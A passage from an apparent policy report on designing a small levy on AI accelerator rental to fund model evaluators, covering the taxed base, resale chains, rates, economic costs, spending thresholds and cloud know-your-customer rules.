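| B200, November 2026 | $9.52 | $9,520 | 0.03 percent |
| B300, November 2026 | $10.85 | $10,850 | 0.03 percent |

A fixed charge thus protects the fund when prices fall, but it takes the largest share of the rental cost on old, cheap chips, and frontier developers mostly want new ones. It would also raise less for the same work with each new generation of chips. Suppose a training job takes 3 million hours on H100s, and B200s can do it three times as fast. Moving the job to B200s raises the rental cost from $8.2 million to $9.5 million but cuts the fixed charge from $8,220 to $2,740. A percentage levy would rise with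 the rental cost. The law could set a separate charge for each chip, based on its speed, but officials would have to update the list with every release. They would also have to decide what counts as one chip, since a B200 is made of two large pieces of silicon joined together.

If the levy is a percentage, the fund's income rises and falls with the market. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that the spot price of renting a B200 rose by 28 percent between May and November 2026. Prices under two-year contracts rose by only 14 percent, so a fund that relied on long contracts would have gained less. At the end of November the market seemed to be turning. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of computing power, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that SpaceX had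 cut the rent on its Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. If a developer's monthly bill of $100 million fell by the same proportion, a 0.1 percent levy would bring in about $71,000 instead of $100,000. The evaluators' costs would not fall with it, so the fund would need a reserve.

A percentage is still the better main rule, because it needs no list of chips and keeps pace with new ones. But nobody can shrink chip-hours by rewriting a contract, so the law should also require providers to record them for use when the invoice price is missing or unreliable.

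### When the invoice price is misleading

Bundles are the most common difficulty. Suppose a provider sells accelerators, storage and support together for $120 million a month. If the invoice has only one line, the authority can't see how much is for accelerators. If it has separate lines, the provider and customer could list storage at $60 million when it is worth half that. The authority can instead divide the total in proportion to the price of each part sold separately. If the accelerators would cost $110 million alone and the other services $30 million, the accelerators' share is 110/140 of the total, or about $94.3 million. A provider that won't supply the separate prices should have to charge the levy on the whole $120 million. Many US states treat bundles this way under their sales taxes, and the rule gives sellers a good reason to itemize.

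When a customer gets a discount for a long commitment, the levy should apply to the discounted price. Cape Fear Advisors found that customers with contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price. They pay less because they take on the risk that the chips will lose value. The law only has to make sure that the taxed amount includes everything the customer pays for the rental, including advance payments. For example, if a customer pays $1.2 billion in advance for three years and then a token sum for each hour of use, spreading the advance payment over the 36 months adds about $33 million to each month's taxed amount.

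Cloud providers also give customers, especially young companies, credits to spend on computing. When a shop issues its own coupon, most US states charge sales tax on the reduced price, but when a manufacturer reimburses the shop, they tax the full price because the shop still receives it. Similarly, a credit that a provider gives away is a discount and should reduce the base, but a credit that the customer or anyone else has paid for, in cash or otherwise, should not. For example, if a developer gets $50 million of credits for agreeing to use no other cloud, the credits belong in the base because the agreement is worth money to the provider.

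The same principle covers computing that a provider supplies in exchange for shares. When Amazon invests cash in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's chips at the normal price, the invoice is accurate, so no special rule is needed. In the earlier example, though, the provider charged $60 million and took shares for the other $40 million. A private company's shares have no daily market price, so the computing is easier to value than the shares. The authority would multiply the chip-hours by a market rate for the same chip.

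It would have to choose that rate carefully. 50,000 H100s running for a month provide 36.5 million chip-hours, which are worth $100 million at the October price for completed rentals and $129 million at the median advertised rate. A short-term price would exaggerate the value of a five-year deal even more, perhaps fourfold. Private firms already publish suitable figures. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from hyperscalers, specialized clouds and online marketplaces, which the firm combines with its own surveys of contract prices. The firm's longer-running indexes, described in *The Great GPU Shortage*, cover most major GPUs on terms from on-demand to five years. These indexes are much less useful for Google's TPUs, which few companies rent out, so the best comparison for TPUs is what Google charges its other large customers.

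A developer and a provider may also owe each other money. Amazon, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. If Anthropic owed Amazon $100 million for accelerators one month and Amazon owed Anthropic $30 million from model sales, they could settle with a single payment of $70 million. The taxed amount would still be $100 million, because Anthropic would have given up the $30 million it was owed as part of its payment for the chips.

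The levy also applies to payments for idle chips. Large customers often commit to pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether they use it or not. Exempting idle time would reward developers for reporting it, and someone would have to check every claim. The exemption would also be wrong in principle, because customers are paying partly to have chips ready at any moment.

### Training services and finished models

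Under a managed training service, the provider chooses the machines, starts the job and restarts it after a failure. If the customer supplies the training code, the accelerator part of the fee belongs in the base, because the customer is running a program of its choice. That part does not belong in the base if the customer only uploads examples to fine-tune the provider's own model (adapt it to a particular task) and the provider keeps the adapted model on its servers, because the customer is then buying a variation on a finished product.

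A provider might also train an entire frontier model for a customer. The customer would choose neither the chips nor the code, so the basic definition would miss one of the largest jobs a cloud could run. The law could cover such jobs by counting any training after which the customer receives the model's parameters. Part of the fee would pay for the provider's engineers, and the authority could separate that part as it would for any other bundle.

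Companies often pay by the token to use a finished model through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to another company's. The levy doesn't apply to these payments, just as it doesn't apply to a ChatGPT subscription. If the company that runs the model rents its chips, it already owes the levy on that rental, and charging its customers too would tax the same computing twice. If it owns the chips, the separate rules for own use apply. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who buys queries from another company's model often can't find out how much compute they took, so the developer would struggle to report the amount anyway.

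Some companies could escape the levy by using an API instead of renting chips, but they would save almost nothing. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, costs between 12 and 35 cents per million output tokens on rented chips that are always busy. A 0.1 percent levy would add at most 0.04 cents per million tokens. A more serious risk is that the parties will describe a rental as API access. If a developer uploads its own model to a cloud and the cloud bills it by the token for running it, the developer has still chosen the program, so the charge belongs in the taxed amount.

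### Computing that is sold more than once

A levy on every rental would tax some computing several times. Suppose a finance company rents chips to a cloud operator for $60 million. The operator installs and runs them, and rents them to a broker for $80 million. The broker finds a developer that will pay $100 million. With a 0.1 percent levy on each rental, and each firm adding the levy it has paid to its own price, the fund receives:

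- $60,000 on the rental to the cloud operator
- $80,060 on the rental to the broker
- $100,140 on the rental to the developer

The levies total $240,200, although the developer has used only $100 million of computing. If one company did all three firms' work, it would rent the chips once and owe $100,000. Nearly all of the extra $140,200 comes from taxing the same chips three times, and only $200 comes from charging the levy on earlier levies. Such a levy, which economists call a cascading tax, therefore favors large companies that own every stage over specialists that trade with one another.

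One solution is to exempt rentals for resale, as Chicago does, so that only the broker collects the levy, charging the developer $100,000. This requires little paperwork, but the fund gets nothing if the broker goes out of business before handing over the money.

The other solution is to charge the levy on every rental in the chain and give each firm credit for what it has already paid, as countries with a value-added tax do. The finance company collects $60,000 from the cloud operator and pays it to the fund. The operator collects $80,000 from the broker, subtracts the $60,000 it paid, and pays the fund $20,000. The broker collects $100,000 from the developer, subtracts $80,000, and pays the fund another $20,000. The fund again receives $100,000, but now it loses only $20,000 if the broker disappears. But every firm in the chain has to register and file returns, including brokers far too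 small to owe the levy on their own use. With so few chains to supervise and so little money at stake in each, exempting registered resellers is probably enough.

Developers sometimes become resellers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI startups have been quietly looking for tenants. A developer can't claim an exemption in advance for chips that it expected to use, so it needs a credit afterwards. Suppose it has paid the levy on chips that cost it $10 million to rent, and then lets another company use them for $7 million. It should get back $7,000, the levy on the $7 million it received. The levy still applies to the $3 million it lost by reserving more than it needed, as it would if the chips had stood idle.

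## The rate needed and what it would cost the market

The rate of the levy is the yearly cost of evaluation divided by the yearly rental it applies to. Existing budgets give a fair idea of the cost. The size of the rental market is much less certain, and most of the calculations below assume a round $100 billion a year.

### What evaluators spend now

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11 million and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million. Congress has not yet decided on that request. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes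 ongoing negotiations, with the government's temporary funding due to run out on December 11.

In June a House committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI through 2032, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said this was too little and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody can yet say exactly how much CAISI needs.

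The UK AI Security Institute has a far larger budget of £66 million per financial year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million. At the same exchange rate, £66 million is about $89 million. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. An evaluator without such access would need a larger budget to do the same work, because it would have to rent accelerators.

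The non-profits are smaller. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, and raised $13.6 million, nearly all in donations, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. METR has probably grown since. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks, received $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That grant may have to last more than a year.

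On these figures, CAISI, the AI Security Institute and METR together come to about $108 million a year, and more than four-fifths of that is British. A levy that raised $100 million a year would nearly double the total and match Obernolte's amendment, so it is a reasonable low case.

The high case is based on Anthropic and Accenture, which have said they will together spend at least $400 million a year on embedded evaluation of one developer's models. A fund would need $2 billion a year to pay for work on that scale at five developers. This may be more than good evaluation requires.

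### The size of the rental market

Most of the large AI spending figures in the news are for building data centers and filling them with chips, so they are a poor guide to rental revenue, which the levy would tax. If a provider spends $40 billion on a data center this year and rents it out for $12 billion a year over the following five, the levy would have nothing to tax this year and $12 billion to tax in each of the next five. Construction figures also include machines that companies build for their own use, such as those on which Google trains Gemini.

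Company accounts give a closer estimate but are still hard to use. The cloud revenue that Amazon, Microsoft and Google report includes storage, databases and other software. Specialized clouds earn most of their revenue from accelerators, but adding it to the three larger companies' revenue would count some chips twice. IREN, for example, rents capacity to Microsoft. If Microsoft rents the same chips to a developer, both companies record revenue from them.

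The $100 billion figure is therefore an assumption, and the true figure could easily be half or double that. It is a sixth of the $600 billion that Vanderbilt Law School gives for the whole cloud market. At late November's price of $9.52 per chip per hour, $100 billion would rent 1.2 million of Nvidia's B200 chips for a year. It is also what 2.5 gigawatts of data centers would earn at CoreWeave's reported revenue per megawatt, or what about 10 gigawatts would earn at the rate Microsoft pays IREN.

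The base also has to be limited to rental above the threshold. If twelve developers rented a total of $100 billion of accelerators and each paid no levy on its first $500 million, the base would be $94 billion. Customers below the threshold would add nothing. The base would be smaller still if only one country imposed the levy.

The table divides each level of funding by three possible sizes of the base.

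| Money needed per year | $50 billion base | $100 billion base | $200 billion base |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.2 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.05 percent |
| $400 million | 0.8 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.2 percent |
| $2 billion | 4 percent | 2 percent | 1 percent |

If the assumption about the market is roughly right, the 0.1 percent rate in the earlier examples would raise enough to double today's evaluation budgets. It is far too low to fund a team like Accenture's inside every frontier developer, which would take a rate of 1 percent or more. At 2 percent, a developer with a monthly cloud bill of $100 million would notice the extra $2 million.

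### The levy on one training run

A training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, shows what these rates mean for a single project.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach 40 percent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The run then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2.74 an hour, renting the chips costs $190 million, and a 0.1 percent levy adds $190,000.

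Heim and colleagues are less optimistic. They estimate 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million chip-hours, which means the chips reach only about a fifth of their top speed. Newer chips need fewer hours but cost more per hour. The last row of the table is based on the same assumption as before, that a B200 does the work of three H100s.

| Run of 10^26 operations | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Rental | Levy at 0.1 percent | Levy at 2 percent |
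|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at 40 percent of top speed | 69 million | $2.74 | $190 million | $190,000 | $3.8 million |
| H100s, Heim and colleagues' estimate | 130 million | $2.74 | $355 million | $355,000 | $7.1 million |
| B200s, three times as fast | 23 million | $9.52 | $220 million | $220,000 | $4.4 million |

None of these runs costs $500 million, so a developer that rented accelerators only for one such run that year would stay below the threshold and owe no levy. The charges in the table apply to a developer that has already passed the threshold, most likely because it also pays for experiments, failed runs and the chips that serve its users.

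### The objection to taxing inputs

Many economists dislike any tax on computing, however the law defines it. Their main reason is a principle called production efficiency. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people finally consume but not the inputs that businesses buy from one another.

Suppose a drug company can screen a set of molecules with $100,000 of accelerator time or $103,000 of laboratory work. A 5 percent tax raises the cost of computing to $105,000, so the company chooses the laboratory. The screening then uses $3,000 more in labor and materials than it needed to, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished drug would not have this effect, because the company would owe the same tax whichever method it chose.

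Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply this result to AI in their study for the Brookings Institution, the source of the comparison with taxing steel. They treat compute as capital, since companies can always build more of it, and argue that taxing the normal return on it would discourage investment. They would rather tax AI services when people buy them for their own use, for instance by charging sales tax on a chatbot subscription and exempting businesses. In their view, compute taxes will matter mainly in a later period, if AI systems come to accumulate resources for their own ends. Until then, they advise exempting AI development, the activity that an evaluation levy is meant to charge.

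The economist Brian Albrecht is harsher in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. He argues that a tax on computing spreads to every product that relies on it, and compares it with tariffs on car parts, where he says a 10 percent charge can become an effective 30 percent on the finished car. He also thinks the right tax might be negative, because a company that trains a model or makes the millionth chip may teach the rest of the industry something without being paid for it. This is the usual argument for a subsidy, but Albrecht doubts that anyone knows enough to design one well.

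His last complaint is that a compute tax wouldn't raise much. He quotes Korinek, who expects it to bring in only "a little bit of money". Both are thinking of payments to large numbers of workers who lose their jobs to AI. Evaluators need very little by comparison, so the low revenue is a reason to keep the levy's purpose narrow.

Gordon and Patel make a related point in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington. A tax that slows AI down a lot shrinks its own base, so lawmakers have to choose between slowing AI and raising a lot of money. The choice is easy for an evaluation levy, because its aim is to raise money. But Gordon and Patel also warn that the base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If developers learned to train equally good models on half the chips and didn't spend the savings on more computing,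 the rate would have to double to pay for the same evaluators.

Other economists accept the 1971 result but question how far it applies. It assumes that the government can tax final goods freely and that production does no uncompensated harm to others. Korinek and Lockwood themselves describe work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which it is worth giving up some production efficiency to steer companies away from technologies that replace workers, if helping those workers afterwards is costly. This is an argument for a tax large enough to change what companies build, so it gives little support to a levy of 0.1 percent.

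Faivre and Cen give a more practical defense. Governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI specialists, and a tax uses collection and enforcement systems that already exist. In the United States, Congress can also pass major tax laws with a simple majority, while most other legislation needs a larger majority to overcome a Senate filibuster. An economist who takes production efficiency seriously could still reply that Congress should fund CAISI from general taxation. The importance of that objection depends on how much damage the levy would do.

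### Estimating the loss

There is a standard approximation for the damage. When a tax raises the price of something, people buy less of it, and some purchases that would have been worthwhile no longer happen. The value that disappears is called lost surplus, or deadweight loss:

lost surplus ≈ ½ × elasticity × rate² × base

The elasticity is the percentage by which rental falls when the price rises by 1 percent. If it is 1 and the base is $100 billion, a levy of 0.1 percent reduces rental by 0.1 percent, or $100 million. Customers give up only the computing that was worth less than 0.1 percent above its price. On average, that computing was worth 0.05 percent more than its price, so customers lose 0.05 percent of $100 million, or $50,000, by giving it up.

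| Rate | Money raised, before the base shrinks | Lost surplus | Loss per $100 raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $100 million | $50,000 | $0.05 |
| 0.4 percent | $400 million | $800,000 | $0.20 |
| 2 percent | $2 billion | $20 million | $1.00 |
| 5 percent | $5 billion | $125 million | $2.50 |

The loss grows with the square of the rate because a higher rate deters more computing, including more valuable computing. In the drug company's case, a 0.1 percent levy would raise the cost of the accelerators to $100,100, and the company would keep using them. Even if the levy tripled by the time it reached the final product, as in Albrecht's example of car parts, it would be only 0.3 percent.

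The elasticity of 1 is a guess, but the loss from a 0.1 percent levy would still be only $150,000 if the elasticity were 3. A more serious weakness is that the formula leaves out existing taxes on computing. If those taxes already added 5 percent to the price, the computing that customers gave up because of the levy would be worth about 5 percent more than it cost to provide. This would add about $5 million to the loss, a hundred times the original estimate of $50,000.

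The error could also go the other way. Korinek and Lockwood note that when a company can deduct its interest payments and write off equipment faster than it wears out, the effective tax rate on a debt-financed investment can be negative, which amounts to a subsidy. Virginia also exempts data-center equipment from sales tax. If computing received a net subsidy of 5 percent, the levy would offset a small part of it and the economy would gain about $5 million. In either case, the gain or loss is about a twentieth of the money raised, so the production-efficiency objection is weak against a levy of 0.1 percent. With a 2 percent levy and an existing tax of 5 percent, the extra loss would be about $120 million a year, and an opponent could fairly ask whether general taxation would be cheaper.

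### Costs outside the formula

Administering the levy could easily cost more than the distortion it causes. Providers would have to change their billing systems, and developers would need staff to check the bills and file the yearly return. If thirty companies each spent $100,000 a year, the total would be $3 million, or sixty times the simple estimate of lost surplus. These costs hardly change with the rate, so they are a reason to involve few companies and to avoid a levy that raises only a few million dollars.

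A badly drawn threshold would also distort developers' spending. If the levy applied to a customer's whole rental as soon as it passed $500 million, one more dollar of spending would trigger a charge of $500,000. Developers just above the threshold would have a reason to cut back or to delay a job until January. Charging only the rental above the threshold, as in the earlier examples, removes the jump.

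The formula also counts all computing that leaves the base as computing that no longer happens. Some of it would move to a country without the levy, or to chips that the developer owns. The fund would lose that revenue, but the only loss to the economy would be the cost of moving. Albrecht expects a tax in the United States alone to push training to Canada or the Gulf states. A developer that moved $1 billion of rental abroad would save $1 million at a rate of 0.1 percent, which is unlikely to cover the lawyers, the new contracts and the delay. At 2 percent it would save $20 million, enough to make the move worth considering.

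A small levy may grow, because once providers have built the billing system, a government short of money can easily raise the rate and spend the extra on something else. Chicago's rate for cloud products has nearly tripled since 2016. Raising an evaluation levy from 0.1 to 5 percent would multiply revenue by about fifty and the lost surplus by 2,500. The law could set a maximum rate or limit the yearly proceeds, as Virginia did with its electricity charge. A later legislature could repeal such a limit, but it would have to do so openly.

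### Who bears the levy when chips are scarce

For a small levy, the share of the cost that falls on the customer is roughly

customer's share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where the supply elasticity is the percentage by which providers offer more chips when the price rises by 1 percent. In the September example, the developer bore $60,000 of a $100,000 levy. That is the result if the supply elasticity is 1.5 and the demand elasticity is 1.

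When chips are scarce, providers have already rented out everything they have and can't quickly get more. The price is already the most customers will pay for that many chips. If a provider added the levy on top, some customers would rent less and leave it with idle machines, so it must lower its own price instead. With a supply elasticity of 0.1 and a demand elasticity of 1, customers bear about 9 percent of the levy and providers about 91 percent. The levy also does very little damage in this case, because the same chips keep doing much the same work.

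When chips are plentiful, customers rather than providers bear most of the levy. Providers with idle machines compete until the price barely covers the cost of running them, and they would rather switch a machine off than rent it at a loss. With a supply elasticity of 10, customers bear about 91 percent of the levy. Customers also bear most of it in the long run, even if chips are scarce now, because investors will build new data centers only if they expect a normal return. The surplus of chips that appeared at the end of November 2026 would therefore tend to shift the burden from providers to developers.

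Chipmakers could bear part of the cost. If providers earn less from each chip, they will pay less for the next one, and a chipmaker with a large profit margin may cut its price to keep the sale. Korinek and Lockwood regard taxes on profits above the normal return on investment as an efficient way to raise money. But a levy on chip rental would reach those profits only indirectly, and nobody could say in advance how much chipmakers would absorb.

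Existing contracts would delay all of this. Cloud prices usually exclude taxes, so a developer partway through a five-year contract would pay the full levy until it could negotiate a new price.

The threshold for owing the levy also affects who bears it. Suppose chips are scarce and rent for $10 an hour, and only the largest developers owe the levy. A provider has no reason to accept $9.99 after the levy from a large developer if a smaller customer, who owes no levy, will pay $10. The large developer therefore has to pay $10.01, including the levy, to keep its chips, and bears the whole levy despite the shortage. But if the largest developers rent most of the chips, there are too few other customers to replace them at $10, and the provider has to absorb part of the levy.

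## The size threshold and customer checks

At a rate of 0.1 percent, a customer that rents $2 million of accelerators a year would owe $2,000, which could easily be less than the cost of billing, reporting and checking the levy. A threshold exempts such customers and concentrates the levy on companies that can afford to build frontier models or run them on a large scale.

A high threshold loses the fund little money. If the law lowered it from $500 million to $100 million a year, twelve large developers would each owe the levy on another $400 million of rental. That would add $4.8 billion to the levy's base but only $4.8 million to the fund. Customers who rent between $100 million and $500 million would also start to pay, but the authority would have to find and check each one.

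### What the threshold could count

Yearly spending is the simplest measure because it comes from the same invoices as the levy, but it changes with rental prices. A developer that rents 7,000 B200s all year at $9.52 an hour spends $584 million and owes the levy. If the price fell by 29 percent, about as much as SpaceX's did in November 2026, the same chips would cost $414 million and the developer would owe nothing. The law could avoid this by adjusting the threshold each year using an index of rental prices.

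A threshold measured in chip-hours doesn't change with rental prices, but it ignores differences in chip speed. A customer renting H100s would reach a threshold of 100 million chip-hours after spending $274 million. A customer renting B200s would reach it after spending $952 million and getting perhaps three times as much computing done. Officials would therefore have to give each type of chip a weight. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses weights to combine different types of chip in its plan for verifying a slowdown in AI development. Under that plan, each AI company would log everything it runs in GPU-hours, along with the type of chip. If developers kept such logs, a tax office could compare them with the providers' records.

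The threshold could also depend on the size of a cluster, a group of chips wired together to work on one job. The 2023 executive order that introduced the 10^26 threshold for training also set one for clusters, at 10^20 operations a second in a single data center, or about 100,000 H100s. A developer that rented such a cluster for one month would cross the threshold and spend $200 million, while one that rented five clusters of 20,000 H100s in different cities for a year would spend $2.4 billion without crossing it. Cluster size can help a regulator identify who could train a very large model, but it's a poor guide to who should pay for evaluation.

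Spending is the best main test for a levy. When a customer's invoices are missing or unreliable, chip-hours can replace spending, both in this test and in calculating the taxed amount.

### Why 10^26 operations is a different test

The 10^26 threshold doesn't suit the levy because it applies to the training of a single model, while the levy depends on everything a company rents in a year.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The LessWrong user backslashN quoted Kaplan's remark that many of the models used considerably less, and added that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's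 Shortform*). Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26. Even so, a levy that applied only to models above that threshold would miss most of a leading developer's releases.

The developer in the earlier example, with $1.2 billion of yearly rental, could easily be in this position. Suppose it trains three models, each using 5 × 10^25 operations and costing $95 million, and spends another $315 million on experiments and $600 million on running its models for users. None of its models reaches 10^26 operations, but the company is $700 million over the spending threshold.

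Operations are also harder for a provider to count than dollars. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose calculating them from the chip-hours on the customer's bill, but the bill doesn't show how close to top speed the chips ran. At top speed, H100s would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 28 million chip-hours, compared with 69 million in the earlier estimate. Egan and Heim add that developers refine their models as they go, so the total computing for a model may be two to four times that of the final training run.

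One difficulty with a spending threshold is that it covers companies that train no models. A company that rents $800 million of accelerators a year to run open-weight models built by others owes $300,000. A possible justification is that the company makes its money from the kind of model the evaluators test. Exempting it would require someone to distinguish running a model from training one, which a spending threshold otherwise makes unnecessary.

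### Adding up rental from several clouds

Large developers often rent from more than one provider. Suppose a developer rents from three clouds, at the same monthly cost all year.

| Accelerator rental | Cloud A | Cloud B | Cloud C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each month | $25 million | $20 million | $15 million | $60 million |
| January to September | $225 million | $180 million | $135 million | $540 million |
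| Full year | $300 million | $240 million | $180 million | $720 million |

The developer passes $500 million in September, but never at any one cloud provider. If each provider looked only at its own bills, none would charge the levy, and the fund would lose $220,000.

A tax authority can add up the bills if every provider reports them under the customer's taxpayer number. The procedure would have four steps.

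1. Each month, every provider reports the taxpayer number, accelerator charges and chip-hours of its large customers.
2. The authority adds up the charges for each number, and then for all the numbers that belong to the same corporate group.
3. When a group's total passes the threshold, the authority tells its providers to start charging the levy.
4. After the end of the year, the developer files a return that corrects any error.

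In the example, the September reports arrive in October and the cloud providers start charging in November. They collect $120,000 on the last two months' rental, and the developer pays the other $100,000 with its return. American tax officials already do something similar with card payments. Payment processors report each merchant's receipts under its taxpayer number, so a shop that uses two processors can't easily hide the sales made through one of them.

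Providers wouldn't have to report every customer. If they left out those who spend less than $10 million a year with them, a developer would need more than fifty providers to spend $500 million in a year without being reported.

The order to start charging would reveal something about the developer's spending with other providers. At the end of September, Cloud A has billed the developer for $225 million. When the authority tells it to charge the levy, Cloud A can work out that the developer has spent at least $275 million elsewhere. This matters if Cloud A also builds AI models and competes with the developer. A developer that wanted to keep its other contracts secret could be allowed to pay the authority directly, with its providers only sending in reports.

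### Which companies count as one customer

A provider will miscalculate the levy if it has the wrong number or doesn't know whom it is really renting to. It needs to know a large customer's legal identity, who controls it, which other companies have the same owner, and whether it resells what it rents.

A customer's legal identity is that of the company that signed the contract, which may not be the developer's best-known company. A developer could run its research through one subsidiary and its products through another, each with its own taxpayer number and cloud account. If each rented $400 million of accelerators, neither would pass the threshold alone, though the developer had spent $800 million. The law should therefore apply the threshold to the combined spending of all companies under common control. US tax law already combines such companies for some purposes, such as deciding which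 businesses are small enough to use simpler accounting rules.

Control should mean something like a majority of the votes. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic don't make it part of either company, so its rental shouldn't be added to theirs. The provider could ask the customer to name its ultimate parent and pass the answer to the tax authority, which can compare it with the group's corporate tax returns, so the provider needn't investigate ownership in depth. Foreign parents and privately held companies would take more work, because they may not appear in those returns.

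Resellers need separate treatment because they aren't the final users. If a broker rents $600 million of accelerators and divides them equally among six laboratories, each laboratory has used $100 million and none should pay. If the broker passes them all on to one developer, that developer has passed the threshold. Only the broker can tell the two cases apart, so a reseller that claims an exemption should have to identify its customers and report how much each one rents, as the first provider would.

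Deliberate splitting is mostly the same matching problem. Banks call it "structuring". They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people began to divide larger sums between accounts or days to avoid the reports, and Congress made that a crime. Splitting rental among clouds would achieve nothing once the authority added up the reports, and splitting it among subsidiaries would work only if the developer hid who owned them. A developer that divided $1 billion of rental between two companies with no visible connection could save $500,000 a year, but it would risk a fine for lying about their ownership. A developer could also delay some rental until January, but with a levy of 0.1 percent, delaying $100 million of work would save at most $100,000, which is too little to justify waiting a month for a new model.

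### Checks on the largest users

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their customers are and who owns them. Several proposals would extend these checks to cloud providers, for reasons of security rather than tax. The providers would then act in what Heim and colleagues later called the verifier role.

Egan and Heim's plan comes closest to what a levy needs because it applies only to large users. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing used for the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. A provider would monitor each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off access for any customer that reached it without having passed the checks. The government would review the threshold regularly, since developers learn to train equally good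 models with less computing.

Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because they thought most customers would use either far less computing than the threshold or far more. If the same is true of spending, a levy would rarely surprise anyone. The tax authority could still usefully warn a developer when its total spending across all clouds reached $250 million, and again at $400 million.

The information they would collect is close to what a bank asks for. It includes:

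- the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form and registered office
- its directors, senior managers and board members
- a tax number or similar identifier
- the birth date, nationality, home address and government ID number of its key staff and owners
- a general account of what the computing is for
- details of anyone to whom the customer rents the computing on

The provider would report "high-risk" customers to the government, such as companies that have strong links to a country of concern or whose funding is unclear.

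Egan and Heim also saw that a developer could avoid their threshold by using several cloud providers. They proposed that the providers share information with one another, but competitors who discuss their customers may break US antitrust law. They suggest official guidance or new legislation to allow the sharing, along with private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. A levy can avoid the antitrust problem more simply by having each provider report to the tax authority and send nothing to competitors.

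The plan is still a research proposal that no US law has put into effect. Its account of banking is also a warning for any scheme that relies on private companies to report. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should show early that they are willing to impose serious fines.

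### Checks on foreign customers

The US government came closest to requiring customer checks in January 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would apply to American companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice. This is similar to the levy's definition of accelerator rental but much broader, because it includes ordinary servers and free trials and has no minimum spend.

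Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program. Before opening an account, it would determine whether the customer and all the customer's beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner is a person who has substantial control of the customer or at least 25 percent of its ownership. If everyone was American, the rule would ask for nothing more. Otherwise the provider would have to obtain:

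- names and addresses, including where the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses from which the customer connects

The provider would then have to verify the customer's identity, using documents or other methods, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. The program would also have to set out when the provider should refuse or close an account because it couldn't tell who the customer was.

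Foreign resellers would need their own identification programs, and the American provider would have to make sure they had them. Commerce could demand a copy of a reseller's program within ten days. If a provider knew that a reseller hadn't fixed its failures, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The law firm DWT notes that the government couldn't directly enforce the identification rules against foreign resellers, so the whole burden would fall on the provider. A levy could use the same arrangement for a foreign broker that rents accelerators from an American cloud, by making the broker's exemption depend on its reports.

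The proposal would also have required a provider to report to Commerce when it knew that a transaction with a foreign person could result in the training of a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and include payment details and information about the training run. Commerce was to define the technical conditions separately. A customer that began with harmless work and later moved to a large training run could also trigger a report.

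According to DWT, the maximum civil penalty for violating these duties was $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a month's rental of $100 million, the maximum would be $200 million, or 2,000 times the levy on the same bill. Such a penalty may be appropriate for a provider that helps a hostile government, but not for one that fills in a tax report carelessly.

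Commerce had not made the rule final by March 2025 and doesn't appear to have done so since. The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump issued the one on identity checks in January 2021, and it is still in force. In January 2025 he revoked the other, which called for the training reports. A new rule on identity checks would therefore still have a basis, but a rule requiring training reports would need a new basis.

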